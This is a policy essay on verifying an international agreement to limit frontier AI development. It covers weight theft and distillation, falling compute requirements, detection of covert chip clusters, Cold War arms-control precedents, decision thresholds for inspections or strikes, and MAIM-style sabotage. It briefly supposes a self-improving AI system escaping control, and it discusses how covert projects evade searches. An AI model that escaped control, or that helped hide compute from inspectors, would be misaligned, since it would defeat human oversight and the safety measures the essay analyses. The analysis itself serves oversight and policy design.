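Developers can also partially copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training a new model on the stronger one's answers. This requires access to the stronger model but not its weights. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and reports that the armed forces were buying models distilled from American ones or trained on American hardware. So copying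 already contributes to military AI, though these purchases don't show that anyone has stolen a frontier model.

A project with a copied model needs chips only to run it or train it a little further. MIRI's draft sets a lower ceiling for such further training, 10^23 FLOP according to Koopmanschap and Barten. On the same assumptions as before, 10,000 H100s would exceed that ceiling in seven hours, and 16 would exceed it in six months. A search designed to find large training runs could miss both runs.

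The best defence is to stop the copying. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would keep advanced models in guarded data centres with connections so slow that sending out the weights would take decades. A one-terabyte file would take 32 years to send at 1,000 bytes per second. But a data centre that serves millions of people has to send data much faster than that, so its guards would have to make sure the traffic contained answers and not weights. Someone could still use the answers to distil a model. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

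Copying would be most dangerous if the model could do AI research, because the hidden project could then do more research without adding people who might defect or talk to a journalist. A member of the AI Futures team thinks an agreement should start early, because hidden projects would be much more worrying if it started after AI systems had automated the programming involved in AI research.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

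A hidden project can become more dangerous without adding chips, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency almost triples each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, including a guess of four times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

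More recent estimates are higher and even less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. Epoch AI's estimate of progress from this work is a factor of six a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the compute requirement falls for abilities that some model already has. This kind of progress matters for a project trying to reproduce a known system. The headline figure is 60 times a year, but the median of the individual estimates is 16. The researcher who wrote the paper expects about 20 times over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

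Critics responded that newer models do better partly because developers prepare them for the tests and test questions leak into the training data. Either would make progress look faster than it was. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the critics, nonetheless agreed that a threefold gain per year is too low an estimate for catch-up progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, which a hidden project would also have to obtain.

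The table shows how each rate would affect a project trying to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within a year. At the start, the project would need about 40,000 H100s.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10,000 are enough | Time until 16 are enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× (no gain) | 40,000 | 40,000 | never | never |
| 3× | 13,000 | 4,400 | 15 months | 7 years |
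| 6× | 6,600 | 1,100 | 9 months | 4 years |
| 16× | 2,500 | 150 | 6 months | 3 years |
| 60× | 660 | 11 | 4 months | 2 years |

The later columns are the least reliable. The trends come from years in which thousands of researchers had growing amounts of compute and often published their methods, and an agreement could change all of this. If progress fell to a third of its present rate, as the MIRI researcher guesses it would without the top 500 people, a sixfold yearly gain would become a 1.8-fold gain, and the nine months in the table would become 28. There may also be a minimum amount of compute that no algorithm can do without.

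But even slow progress makes an old search less useful, which weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that inspectors need to find the hidden stock only once. Suppose an initial search shows that a country has no hidden site with 10,000 chips, and two years later 1,000 are enough to be dangerous. The original finding is still true, but it doesn't rule out a site with 1,000 chips. Inspectors have to search again, even if nobody has cheated since the agreement began.

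Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten expects mutual checks to fail altogether once a university laboratory has enough hardware to train a dangerous system. He would want an agreement to achieve its purpose before then, and he thinks that point is no more than a few decades away. At the rates in the lower half of the table, the agreement would have only a few years.

### How new cheating erodes confidence

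A state could also start a project the day after the inspectors leave. In the earlier example, a search with a 90% detection probability left a residual probability of 2.4%. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a country without a project has a 1% chance of starting one in the following year. The probability that it has one at the end of the year is

2.4% + (97.6% × 1%) = 3.4%

After ten years without another search, it would be almost 12%.

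A new search can more than make up for this. If it also has a 90% chance of detecting a hidden project, and its failures are independent of the first search's, finding nothing would cut the 3.4% to 0.35%. That is lower than the figure after the first search, because a project that existed from the beginning would have had to escape detection twice.

Repeating the same search lowers the probability much less. A project that escaped the first time probably did so for a reason, such as cooling equipment the image-recognition program doesn't recognise, and the same program would probably miss it again. If the second search missed every project the first had missed but found 90% of new ones, the probability would fall only to 2.6%. To do better, inspectors would need different evidence, such as chip records or interviews, or at least a different team and a program trained on different examples.

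If inspectors could carry out an independent search every year, the probability would settle at about 0.1% just after each search and 1.1% just before the next. They would probably run out of independent methods long before it settled.

Allison and Herzog similarly treat secret nuclear programmes as events that arrive at some average rate. If an average of 0.4 secret programmes succeed per decade, the chance of at least one success in ten years is 33%. They acknowledge that states' decisions to start programmes aren't independent. One accusation or crisis could lead several states to start AI projects together, so a 1% yearly chance could be too high for most years and far too low for the year when that happens.

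A year without news of a hidden project is also weak evidence that none exists. If a defector or an accident had a 10% chance each year of exposing a project, a year without exposure would be equivalent to a search with a 10% detection probability. In the example, the residual probability would then level off at about 9% instead of climbing indefinitely.

The AI Futures Project expects confidence to improve in the long run. By 2040 in its scenario, the governments are very sure that no covert project exists, thanks to lie detectors and methods for checking AI systems without exposing secrets. Nobody has a reliable lie detector yet, so a government deciding today whether to sign shouldn't count on one.

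How often inspectors should search depends on how quickly a hidden project could succeed, as it does for the IAEA. An annual search might find a site with 10,000 chips before it finished a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But the same site could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, which is too fast for any practical search schedule, so inspectors would have to find the chips before anybody connected them.

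### Less time to respond

As time passes, other governments may also have less time to act on a discovery. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had paused. Both countries keep building data centres during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. If the second country secretly resumed development after two years, it would need only 5.74 months to catch up, even though the leader's capability lead had not changed.

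Shorter warning requires better monitoring, and Gan calculates that after 18.9 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months, still short of the 60 months that Plan A's pause is supposed to last.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, so they aren't forecasts. His model is also a better fit for a country that secretly uses its whole growing industry than for one with a fixed stock of hidden chips. In the second case, better algorithms would still shorten the time to catch up, but growth in legal data centres would not, unless the state diverted some of the new chips. Letting compute grow therefore keeps legal projects ahead of a small hidden one, but it also gives any state that openly breaks the agreement or diverts its data centres a faster route to the frontier.

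### A supervised shadow project

If everybody halts frontier development, nobody will know what a hidden team could achieve with the latest methods. Some people have therefore proposed a shadow project, in which an international authority would give a closely supervised team as many chips as the authority thought a covert project might have, and see how far the team got. Governments could use the results to decide when to lower the compute threshold and search for smaller sites.

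One objection is that the team might create the danger it was meant to measure. A MIRI researcher who discusses the idea is undecided. He compares it both to chasing a ghost off a cliff and to the security tests in which companies pay experts to attack their own computers. He points out that if the authority could safely supervise such work, there would have been less need for a halt. But he also dislikes knowing nothing about a rival's possible progress after years or decades.

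The results would be hard to interpret too. The same researcher's guess for the number of unmonitored chips ranges from 10,000 to 500,000, so the authority could choose a project size that was wrong by a factor of 50. If the authority's team failed to build a dangerous system, a more talented or luckier hidden team might still succeed. If the team succeeded, the result would be more informative, but the authority would then have a dangerous system to guard.

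A safer version would stop at abilities that public models already have. The team could try to reproduce an old model with less and less compute, which would measure how fast the compute requirement was falling without producing a more capable system. Even this would be risky, because an efficient training method may be short enough to memorise. If it leaked, it would quickly make every hidden cluster more capable.

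## How much remaining doubt can an agreement tolerate?

A government that has searched well and found nothing must still decide whether to sign an agreement or stay in one. In the earlier example, a good search left a 2.4% chance of a covert project, and measurement can't determine whether that is low enough.

The physicist Allan Krass described this problem in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Scientists can calculate how likely a network of seismographs is to detect an underground nuclear explosion of a given size. But one government might insist on a 90% chance of detection, while another might think 30% would deter any cheat. Krass wrote that there is "no objective answer", because the required chance depends on how hostile the two sides are and what a successful violation would be worth.

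Harack and colleagues reach the same view about AI. They imagine a perfect monitoring system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware. They say how much the other 20% should worry the state's rivals depends on why the parties wanted the agreement.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven, down from about 20. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and Daley points out that every visit would have been both a reassurance and a chance to spy.

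Suppose that 70 tremors a year looked suspicious and the Soviet Union hid five tests among them. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, seven visits would have a 42% chance of catching at least one, and three visits would have a 20% chance. If there were only one hidden test, the chances would be 10% and 4%. These percentages don't determine which chance of detection a president should accept.

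The two governments also disagreed about what to settle first. Krass quotes the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin, who had earlier compared the talks to an argument about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass thinks an American might have replied that there was no point in shooting the bear if nobody could preserve the skin.

The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The two countries then carried out more than a thousand underground tests. A ban with three inspections might have prevented many of these, though nobody knows whether the US Senate would have approved it, or even a ban with seven.

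Gallagher (1999), in *The politics of verification*, follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. As Daley summarises her account, technical evidence rules out some positions, because instruments have known limits and evasion has costs. Politicians then decide how much risk to accept within the range that remains. What counts as adequate verification is therefore a political settlement, which can fail if the coalition behind it breaks up.

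Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests argued that a state could hide explosions by muffling them. Physicists had calculated around 1960 that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would cause a much weaker tremor. According to *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009), opponents were still using this argument in 1999, when the Senate rejected the treaty. An American test in 1966 had reduced the signal by a factor of 70, and monitors could reliably detect about 1 kiloton, so opponents concluded that a state could hide 70 kilotons. Supporters replied that this would need a cavity 200 metres across and a kilometre underground, which nobody had ever built, let alone in secret.

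Some people who object to verification really object to the agreement. The preface to Krass's book says that arguments about verification often conceal arguments about whether arms control is desirable at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that the Reagan administration rejected a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons over verification, then began negotiating new checks in 1987. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on limits to nuclear testing, argues that opponents of a full ban presented ordinary uncertainty as a fatal flaw, and that the main obstacle to further limits was that several American administrations did not want them.

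But bad motives don't make an objection wrong. Someone who wants an AI agreement to fail may still be right that satellites can't find a site with 1,000 chips.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

Krass traces the phrase "adequately verifiable" to President Nixon's instructions for the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, and Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law in 1977. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, the standard meant that American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk early enough for the United States to respond effectively. Experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty nobody could reach, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). They instead graded their confidence from high to very low.

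Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, defended this standard before the Senate in 1979 by arguing that a cheater would face what he called a double bind. Cheating too small to detect would not matter militarily, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, supported his argument with a calculation. A new missile must go through development, testing, production and deployment. If each stage had only a 50% chance of exposure, the chance of hiding all four would be 6%. This assumes that the chances are independent, and exposure helps only if it comes early enough. Milburn and Watman thought a major weapons programme took at least ten years.

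The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, wanted agreements that would also limit ambiguous situations, since even a question with an innocent answer could sour relations. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, attacked the assumptions behind the older standard, arguing that the risk of detection had not deterred the Soviet Union and that some violations, including a new long-range missile, had been militarily significant. Krass thought the new word was mostly symbolic.

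Events partly supported him. In December 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes that this was the first American treaty to allow each side's inspectors onto the other's soil. During the Senate's hearings in 1988, Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefit. CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, from the same debate, describes the purpose of verification similarly. Both definitions are very close to what the Carter administration had called adequate. In 1991 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also detect marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

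*INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Nitze told senators on 28 January that some missiles might still be hidden in the Soviet Union, and that "No verification regime could provide such assurance" that none were. Senator Jesse Helms pointed to a Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that the Soviet Union might have up to 300 more missiles than the 650 it had declared. Nitze answered that a hidden force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and would become less reliable because the Soviet Union could no longer test its missiles in flight. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, although by that estimate the Soviet declaration might have left out almost a third of the missiles.

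Nitze's answer would not work as well for AI. A covert project can test its models inside a building, and better methods make the same chips more useful every year, even though some will fail.

### Nitze's test applied to AI

To apply the test to AI, a government has to know what size of project matters, how long such a project needs, and how long a response takes. The agreement passes if

time to detect + time to respond < time the project needs

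How much undetected cheating an agreement can tolerate is partly a political question. Krass discusses a proposed ban on making material for nuclear weapons, whose supporters would have accepted monitoring that could miss secret production equal to 1% of the American stockpile each year. That much material might not have upset the military balance, but it was enough for at least 1,000 weapons a year. Brown warned that a president who called such monitoring adequate would probably find the figure on the front page of the New York Times. An official who defended a system that could miss 1% of the world's AI compute would have to explain why about 200,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected.

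The time a project needs depends on its size and its goal. The table uses an illustrative case in which an annual search takes up to 12 months to find a project and governments need another six months to stop it. The project's goal is a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's.

| Covert project | Time needed | Margin after 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100s, starting at once | 48 months | 30 months |
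| 10,000 H100s, waiting for better methods | 27 months | 9 months |
| 100,000 H100s, already installed | 5 months | 13 months too late |
| 100,000 H100s, after two years of visible construction | 29 months | 11 months |

The largest site passes only if inspectors can recognise it during construction. The table also assumes that the first search finds the project, which favours the inspectors. If the first search missed it and the next one, a year later, found it, only the project in the first row would still leave enough time.

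Six months may be too little time to respond. Regular inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001, and the United States became aware of a Russian violation after 2010 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) describes several years of meetings in which Russia denied everything. The United States called a meeting of the treaty's verification commission in October 2016, and by February 2017 the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. On these dates, the United States met the first half of Nitze's test by detecting the violation, but its response did not deny Russia the missile.

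Before the signing, the Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* had already argued that detection achieved little if democratic governments then failed to react. An AI agreement that relied on years of diplomacy after each discovery would fail Nitze's test for every project in the table, however good its inspectors were.

### When small violations matter

Brown's double bind is most convincing when an advantage grows slowly. If two countries each have thousands of warheads, ten hidden ones change very little, and a government that discovers them late can still catch up. Krass calls people who reason this way the "substantive" school, in contrast to a "legalistic" school that treats even a trivial violation as a test of resolve and a sign of bad faith. The legalistic approach needs much closer monitoring, so it produces more false alarms.

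Some violations of an AI agreement would resemble the ten extra warheads. If a company trained a slightly better translation system on 50 unregistered chips, governments could discover this a year later, confiscate the chips and suffer no lasting harm.

But a system that could improve itself and escape control might do its damage once, leaving no chance to respond. Krass defines risk as the probability of a successful violation multiplied by its consequences. For example, using invented numbers, a 20% chance of a violation that causes 1 unit of harm is a risk of 0.2, while a 1% chance of one that causes 1,000 units is a risk of 10. An agreement can therefore miss fewer violations than another and still be more dangerous.

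For violations of this kind, the double bind fails if a project small enough to hide could still succeed. Its chances depend partly on how much progress legal developers make. Under AI 2040's Plan A, they would stay far ahead of a hidden site with 100,000 chips, but after a complete halt the same site might take the lead. An agreement that permits little legal progress therefore needs verification that can detect smaller projects.

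A treaty could set a strict standard for anything that might lead to self-improving AI and a looser one for everything else. Inspectors would find this hard to apply, because they usually can't tell which kind of project a building contains until they are inside.

### An imperfect agreement or none

During the 1979 hearings, a senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and suggested that Brown's wife would be suspicious if he called himself adequately faithful to her. Brown replied that in both cases "it would depend upon the alternative offered". People arguing about verification often leave out the alternative. Opponents list the ways a state might cheat, and supporters explain how inspectors would catch it, but neither group says what the state would do without an agreement.

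When the US Senate later approved the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the seventh condition it attached explicitly required the president to weigh the harm from violations of arms control treaties against the treaties' benefits, according to Hafemeister. The president's March 1993 report gave 11 pages to violations and little more than one to the overall assessment.

For AI, the calculation could start from the 2.4% chance of a covert project. If such a project would end in disaster half the time, that chance adds 1.2 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that an open race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and that an agreement would cut the risk from openly known projects to 4%. The total risk under the agreement is then 5.2%, about half that of the race. On these figures, the agreement is safer than the race as long as the chance of a covert project is below 12%.

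All the figures in the table are illustrations, and other assumptions reverse the result.

| Assumption | Risk without agreement | Risk from known projects | Added risk | Total with agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example | 10% | 4% | 2.4% × 50% = 1.2% | 5.2% |
| Poor search | 10% | 4% | 15% × 50% = 7.5% | 11.5% |
| Agreement slows only the honest | 10% | 4% | 10% × 80% = 8% | 12% |
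| The race is fairly safe | 2% | 1% | 2.4% × 50% = 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Agreement may collapse | 10% | 4% | 1.2% + (50% × 12%) = 7.2% | 11.2% |

In the third row, cheating is more common because it is more rewarding, and more dangerous because honest states have stopped developing anything that could counter it. In the last row, the agreement has a 50% chance of collapsing into a race slightly more dangerous than the original one, perhaps because everyone has built more data centres in the meantime.

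The calculation leaves out some harms and benefits. Slower AI development could delay new medicines. Some of the covert risk would also exist without an agreement, since states already run secret military programmes, so 1.2 points may overstate the risk that signing adds. Governments will also disagree about what counts as a disaster. A government that fears defeat by its rival as much as it fears human extinction will use a higher figure than 50%.

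Two officials could therefore accept the same 2.4% figure and still disagree about whether to sign. An official who thinks the race has a 10% chance of killing everyone should tolerate far more doubt than one who thinks the chance is 2%.

Many voters seem able to support an agreement without trusting the other side. In an American poll after the 1980 election, 90% of respondents favoured continuing arms talks with the Soviet Union, and about half of them thought the Soviets would probably break their word.

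### How much certainty to demand

The best argument for near-certainty is that humanity could not recover from an uncontrolled superintelligence. Governments were able to learn from a miss in Iraq, but they might not have that chance with a superintelligence. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the 1.2% in the example applied every year, the risk over a decade would be about 11%.

If the race and the covert project could both kill everyone, though, a government should compare how likely each is to do so. If it refuses an agreement until the chance of cheating is down to 0.1%, it might run the larger risk for years while the race continues. It should insist on near-certainty only if it thinks the race is fairly safe, or if it can get better verification quickly.

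A demand for near-certainty can also become impossible to meet. Krass's third school, the "metaphysical", expects the other side to prove that it is not cheating. He quotes its favourite saying: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". This is true by definition, so no inspection could count against it.

More inspection may not reduce suspicion. Krass describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers who produced the same amount, but could watch only one closely. When the supervisors later had to choose whom to watch, almost all picked the worker they had already been watching, apparently because they suspected that he worked only when observed. Closer inspection also exposes more secrets, which gives an honest state a reason to refuse it.

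Krass prefers a moderate standard based on whether a violation would matter, because it is less vulnerable to false alarms and changes in political mood, and Daley has a similar aim for AI. A moderate standard may work better than you would expect from its detection rate, because a chance of exposure too low to reassure a state's rival could still deter the state. But somebody has to decide in advance which violations would matter. With missiles, officials could count warheads, but nobody knows what size of training run would be dangerous.

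Others would refuse any agreement that they could not verify. *Faulty U.S. Intelligence*, a column by the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, quotes President Carter's promise to Congress, "I will sign no agreement which cannot be verified". Schlafly thought he could not keep it. Carter signed the second strategic arms treaty in 1979 and called it verifiable. It met the standard of the day, but not Schlafly's stricter one.

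The best evidence for this position is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors and which the Soviet Union secretly broke while the United States complied. An unverified treaty can also make honest governments less watchful. But the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so it sacrificed little by joining. Giving up advanced AI would be a far greater sacrifice, so the argument is stronger for AI than for biological weapons.

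Under this rule, no government could sign a detailed AI agreement today. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. If racing for those five years is dangerous, a government might prefer to start with rules that inspectors can already check, such as a register of large sites, and add the rest later.

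### Can inspectors verify Plan A?

Critics of Plan A have focused on what its monitoring would leave to human judgment. One published essay praises the plan for assuming bad faith and making hardware easy to count, but points out that someone would still have to decide whether a gap in the chip accounts was a clerical error or the first sign of a covert project. The essay adds that in the plan's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works but officials explain away the warnings.

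The essay anticipates the reply that the plan relies on incentives rather than character. Each side would keep its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a state that broke the agreement would risk losing the advantage it wanted. The critic answers that this discourages deliberate cheating but doesn't stop an official from misreading ambiguous evidence. The critic's point is fair, and the intelligence agencies' behaviour before the invasion of Iraq supports it. The essay's remedy, a code of conduct for leaders and regulators, seems weak, since the officials most likely to ignore a warning could also ignore the code.

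Another critic doubts that governments could enforce the plan's limits on better algorithms. He imagines an Indian company publishing a seemingly harmless paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics feel that the model has also become smarter, but standard tests don't show it, and American regulators have to decide what to do while complaints arrive about many other models. He and another participant in the online discussion of the plan both propose controls on chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. The critic would destroy many of the existing chips and dismantle the industry that makes advanced ones, which he thinks would be much easier to enforce. The other participant would heavily restrict the supply of chips to slow work on algorithms rather than try to stop it, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

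A member of the AI Futures team thinks that dismantling the chip industry could be as good as Plan A or better. His main worry is that a covert project would matter more afterwards. The team has modelled hidden sites and AI progress together, and he says it isn't obvious which plan would be better. The team also publishes a list of the verification work still needed before governments could carry out Plan A.

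## What response does a given degree of suspicion justify?

Members of an AI agreement will sometimes receive a warning about another member, such as a satellite picture of an unexplained power line or a defector's story. They will have to respond before they know whether it is true.

Suppose a response costs K whether or not the suspicion is right. If a covert project exists, the response has a probability e of stopping it, which averts a harm of H. If p is the probability that the project exists, the expected benefit is p × e × H, so acting is better than doing nothing when

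p > K/(eH)

For example, if H is 100 and e is 50%, a demand for access with a downside of 2 makes sense when p is above 4%. An air strike with a downside of 20 makes sense only when p is above 40%.

Suppose an alarm catches 90% of covert projects but also sounds for 5% of innocent countries. If 20 countries in 1,000 have a project, the alarm sounds for 18 of them and for 49 of the other 980. The probability that a country with an alarm has a project is therefore 18/67, or 27%, which is enough to justify the demand but not the strike. A minister who hears that the alarm "catches 90% of projects" could easily think that 90% of alarms are correct, and order a strike with a 73% chance of hitting an innocent country.

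A second alarm of the same quality would raise the probability to 87% if it were independent of the first, but it would add almost nothing if both came from the same informant.

The 40% threshold also comes from comparing a strike only with doing nothing. If a demand for access works as often as a strike, the strike is never the better choice, because it has greater downsides. If the demand works only 20% of the time, a strike becomes the better choice when the probability that a system exists is above 60%.

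The state's answer to a demand also changes p. If it admits inspectors, and a search with a 90% detection probability finds nothing, p falls from 27% to 3.5%. With the refusal rates used earlier as illustrations, p rises to 33%, still below 40%, if the state refuses open-ended access, and to 72% if it refuses a discreet inspection that honest states rarely turn down.

### When the harm is extinction

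The threshold falls as H rises. The table keeps the same costs and the same 50% chance of success.

| Harm averted, H | Demand for access | Strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.004% |

If H stands for human extinction, it is hard to justify any upper limit on its value. Once H passes about 1,700, a strike would be justified even at the 2.4% suspicion that remained after a good search found nothing. In the last row of the table, a country with a 20% prior could clear itself only through a search with a 99.98% chance of detecting a system if one existed.

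Vice President Dick Cheney reasoned in a similar way, according to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001 Cheney learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. He said that if there was a 1% chance that they were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

At a probability of 1%, the formula justifies spending up to 1% of eH. Treating the threat as certain would justify spending up to 100 times as much.

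One reply to this reasoning is that H is the expected harm from the project in question, and most covert projects would not end the world. If a hidden site had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, an H of 1,000,000 would fall to 1,000, and a strike would again require a p of 4%.

K can be catastrophic too. The United States and China, which are among the countries best able to run a covert project, both have nuclear weapons. Suppose a strike has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war. If that war would be as bad as extinction, the threshold can't fall below 2%/50%, or 4%, however large H is. If the war would be a tenth as bad, the minimum is 0.4%. So people who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about a strike if they differ on how much worse extinction is than a nuclear war that leaves survivors.

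False alarms also recur. If the alarm in the example checked 30 countries once a year, it would give about 15 false alarms in a decade. If a government answered each one with a strike, and each strike carried a 2% risk of starting a major war, it would have a 26% chance of starting at least one such war over the decade.

Finally, a threat deters cheating only if honest states can expect to escape it. Let g be the chance that a cheat is attacked and i the chance that an honest state is. If B is the gain from successful cheating and C the loss from an attack, then

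value of cheating over complying = (1 − g)B − (g − i)C

The table uses a B of 40 and a C of 20.

| When the other side strikes | Cheats attacked | Honest states attacked | Value of cheating over complying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After an alarm | 90% | 5% | −13 |
| When a state can't prove its innocence | 95% | 90% | +1 |

The second policy hits more cheats, yet it makes cheating worthwhile, because an honest state is almost as likely to be attacked.

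### MIRI's last resort

Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement allows a member to use force if it has "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The permitted "Protective Actions" include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Scher and colleagues describe them as a last resort. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

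They argue that most treaties leave such threats unspoken, and that stating them makes deterrence stronger and abuse easier to recognise.

A researcher on the same team goes further and imagines leaders who fear extinction telling other countries that if they can't prove they aren't doing dangerous AI work, the coalition will destroy their means of doing it. He suggests calling this "verification at gunpoint". He expects leaders to spend billions on better verification and not to make such threats lightly.

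The ultimatum reverses the burden of proof in Article XII of the draft, which requires the accuser to have evidence of a violation. The accused must instead prove its innocence, to a standard the accuser chooses. Since no state can prove completely that there is no advanced AI system in its country, a powerful accuser could always say that the evidence fell short. The ultimatum would be less dangerous if it required something a state could do, such as admitting inspectors to a named building.

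The draft also makes it procedurally easier to attack a site than to inspect it. A challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this lets either country block an inspection of its own territory. A Protective Action needs no prior approval, and the council reviews it afterwards. Negotiators could remove the veto on inspections by denying the suspected state a vote.

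### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project. It could start with spying and covert interference with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter states from making the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major powers are already in this situation, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage and by building data centres far from cities.

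Critics of MAIM focus on how little a state can see. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a state could miss a dangerous project that used few chips, or attack a harmless one by mistake. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state would have to attack first, probably on disputed evidence.

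Defenders can reply that deterrence doesn't require complete information. A large AI company has thousands of employees and a lot of software, so a capable intelligence agency has a good chance of infiltrating it. This argument is reasonable for the leading companies, whose locations are well known, but much weaker for a covert project, because a state can't sabotage a site it hasn't found.

Sabotage is also tempting on weak evidence because it seems to do little harm. If it does 5 units of harm and works 20% of the time, the threshold is 25%, so the 27% probability after the alarm would be enough to justify it. But a government that acted on that probability would usually damage an innocent country's computers. The damage may also be temporary. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran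 replaced them and later enriched much more uranium.

### Preventive war under uncertainty

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, models a more general form of the problem. One state can secretly invest in a weapon that would shift the balance of power. Its rival gets an imperfect signal of whether it has invested and can start a preventive war.

A rival's threat to attack a state for arming isn't credible if war would hurt the rival more than the shift in power would. If the shift would hurt it more, the result depends on how well the rival can detect arming. A state that knows it would be detected doesn't arm, because that would bring war, and so there is no war. If detection is poor, the state may arm in the hope of escaping notice. Knowing this, the rival may attack without proof, so some wars will be against states that never armed. Debs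 and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example.

By this reasoning, better monitoring prevents wars as well as cheating. The model also suggests that weaker countries are most at risk of a mistaken attack, because an attacker would lose less in a war against them, even if a stronger state is more likely to cheat. But the model assumes that a preventive war stops the programme, and real attacks have not always done so.

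A sudden improvement in monitoring could be dangerous if a programme were already under way. Allison and Herzog note that a state hiding a nuclear programme might respond by pausing it, abandoning it or rushing to finish it. A demand for access could prompt the same responses, because the state would learn that somebody had noticed the programme.

### The law on self-defence

Article XII of MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

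A covert training run would rarely meet that test. It isn't an armed attack, and its owners may intend no harm to anyone. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require action sooner, but most governments have rejected a general right to use force against a danger that is not yet imminent. Countries outside the agreement would still have the right to object or to defend themselves. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace without waiting for an attack, but the United States and China can each veto this.

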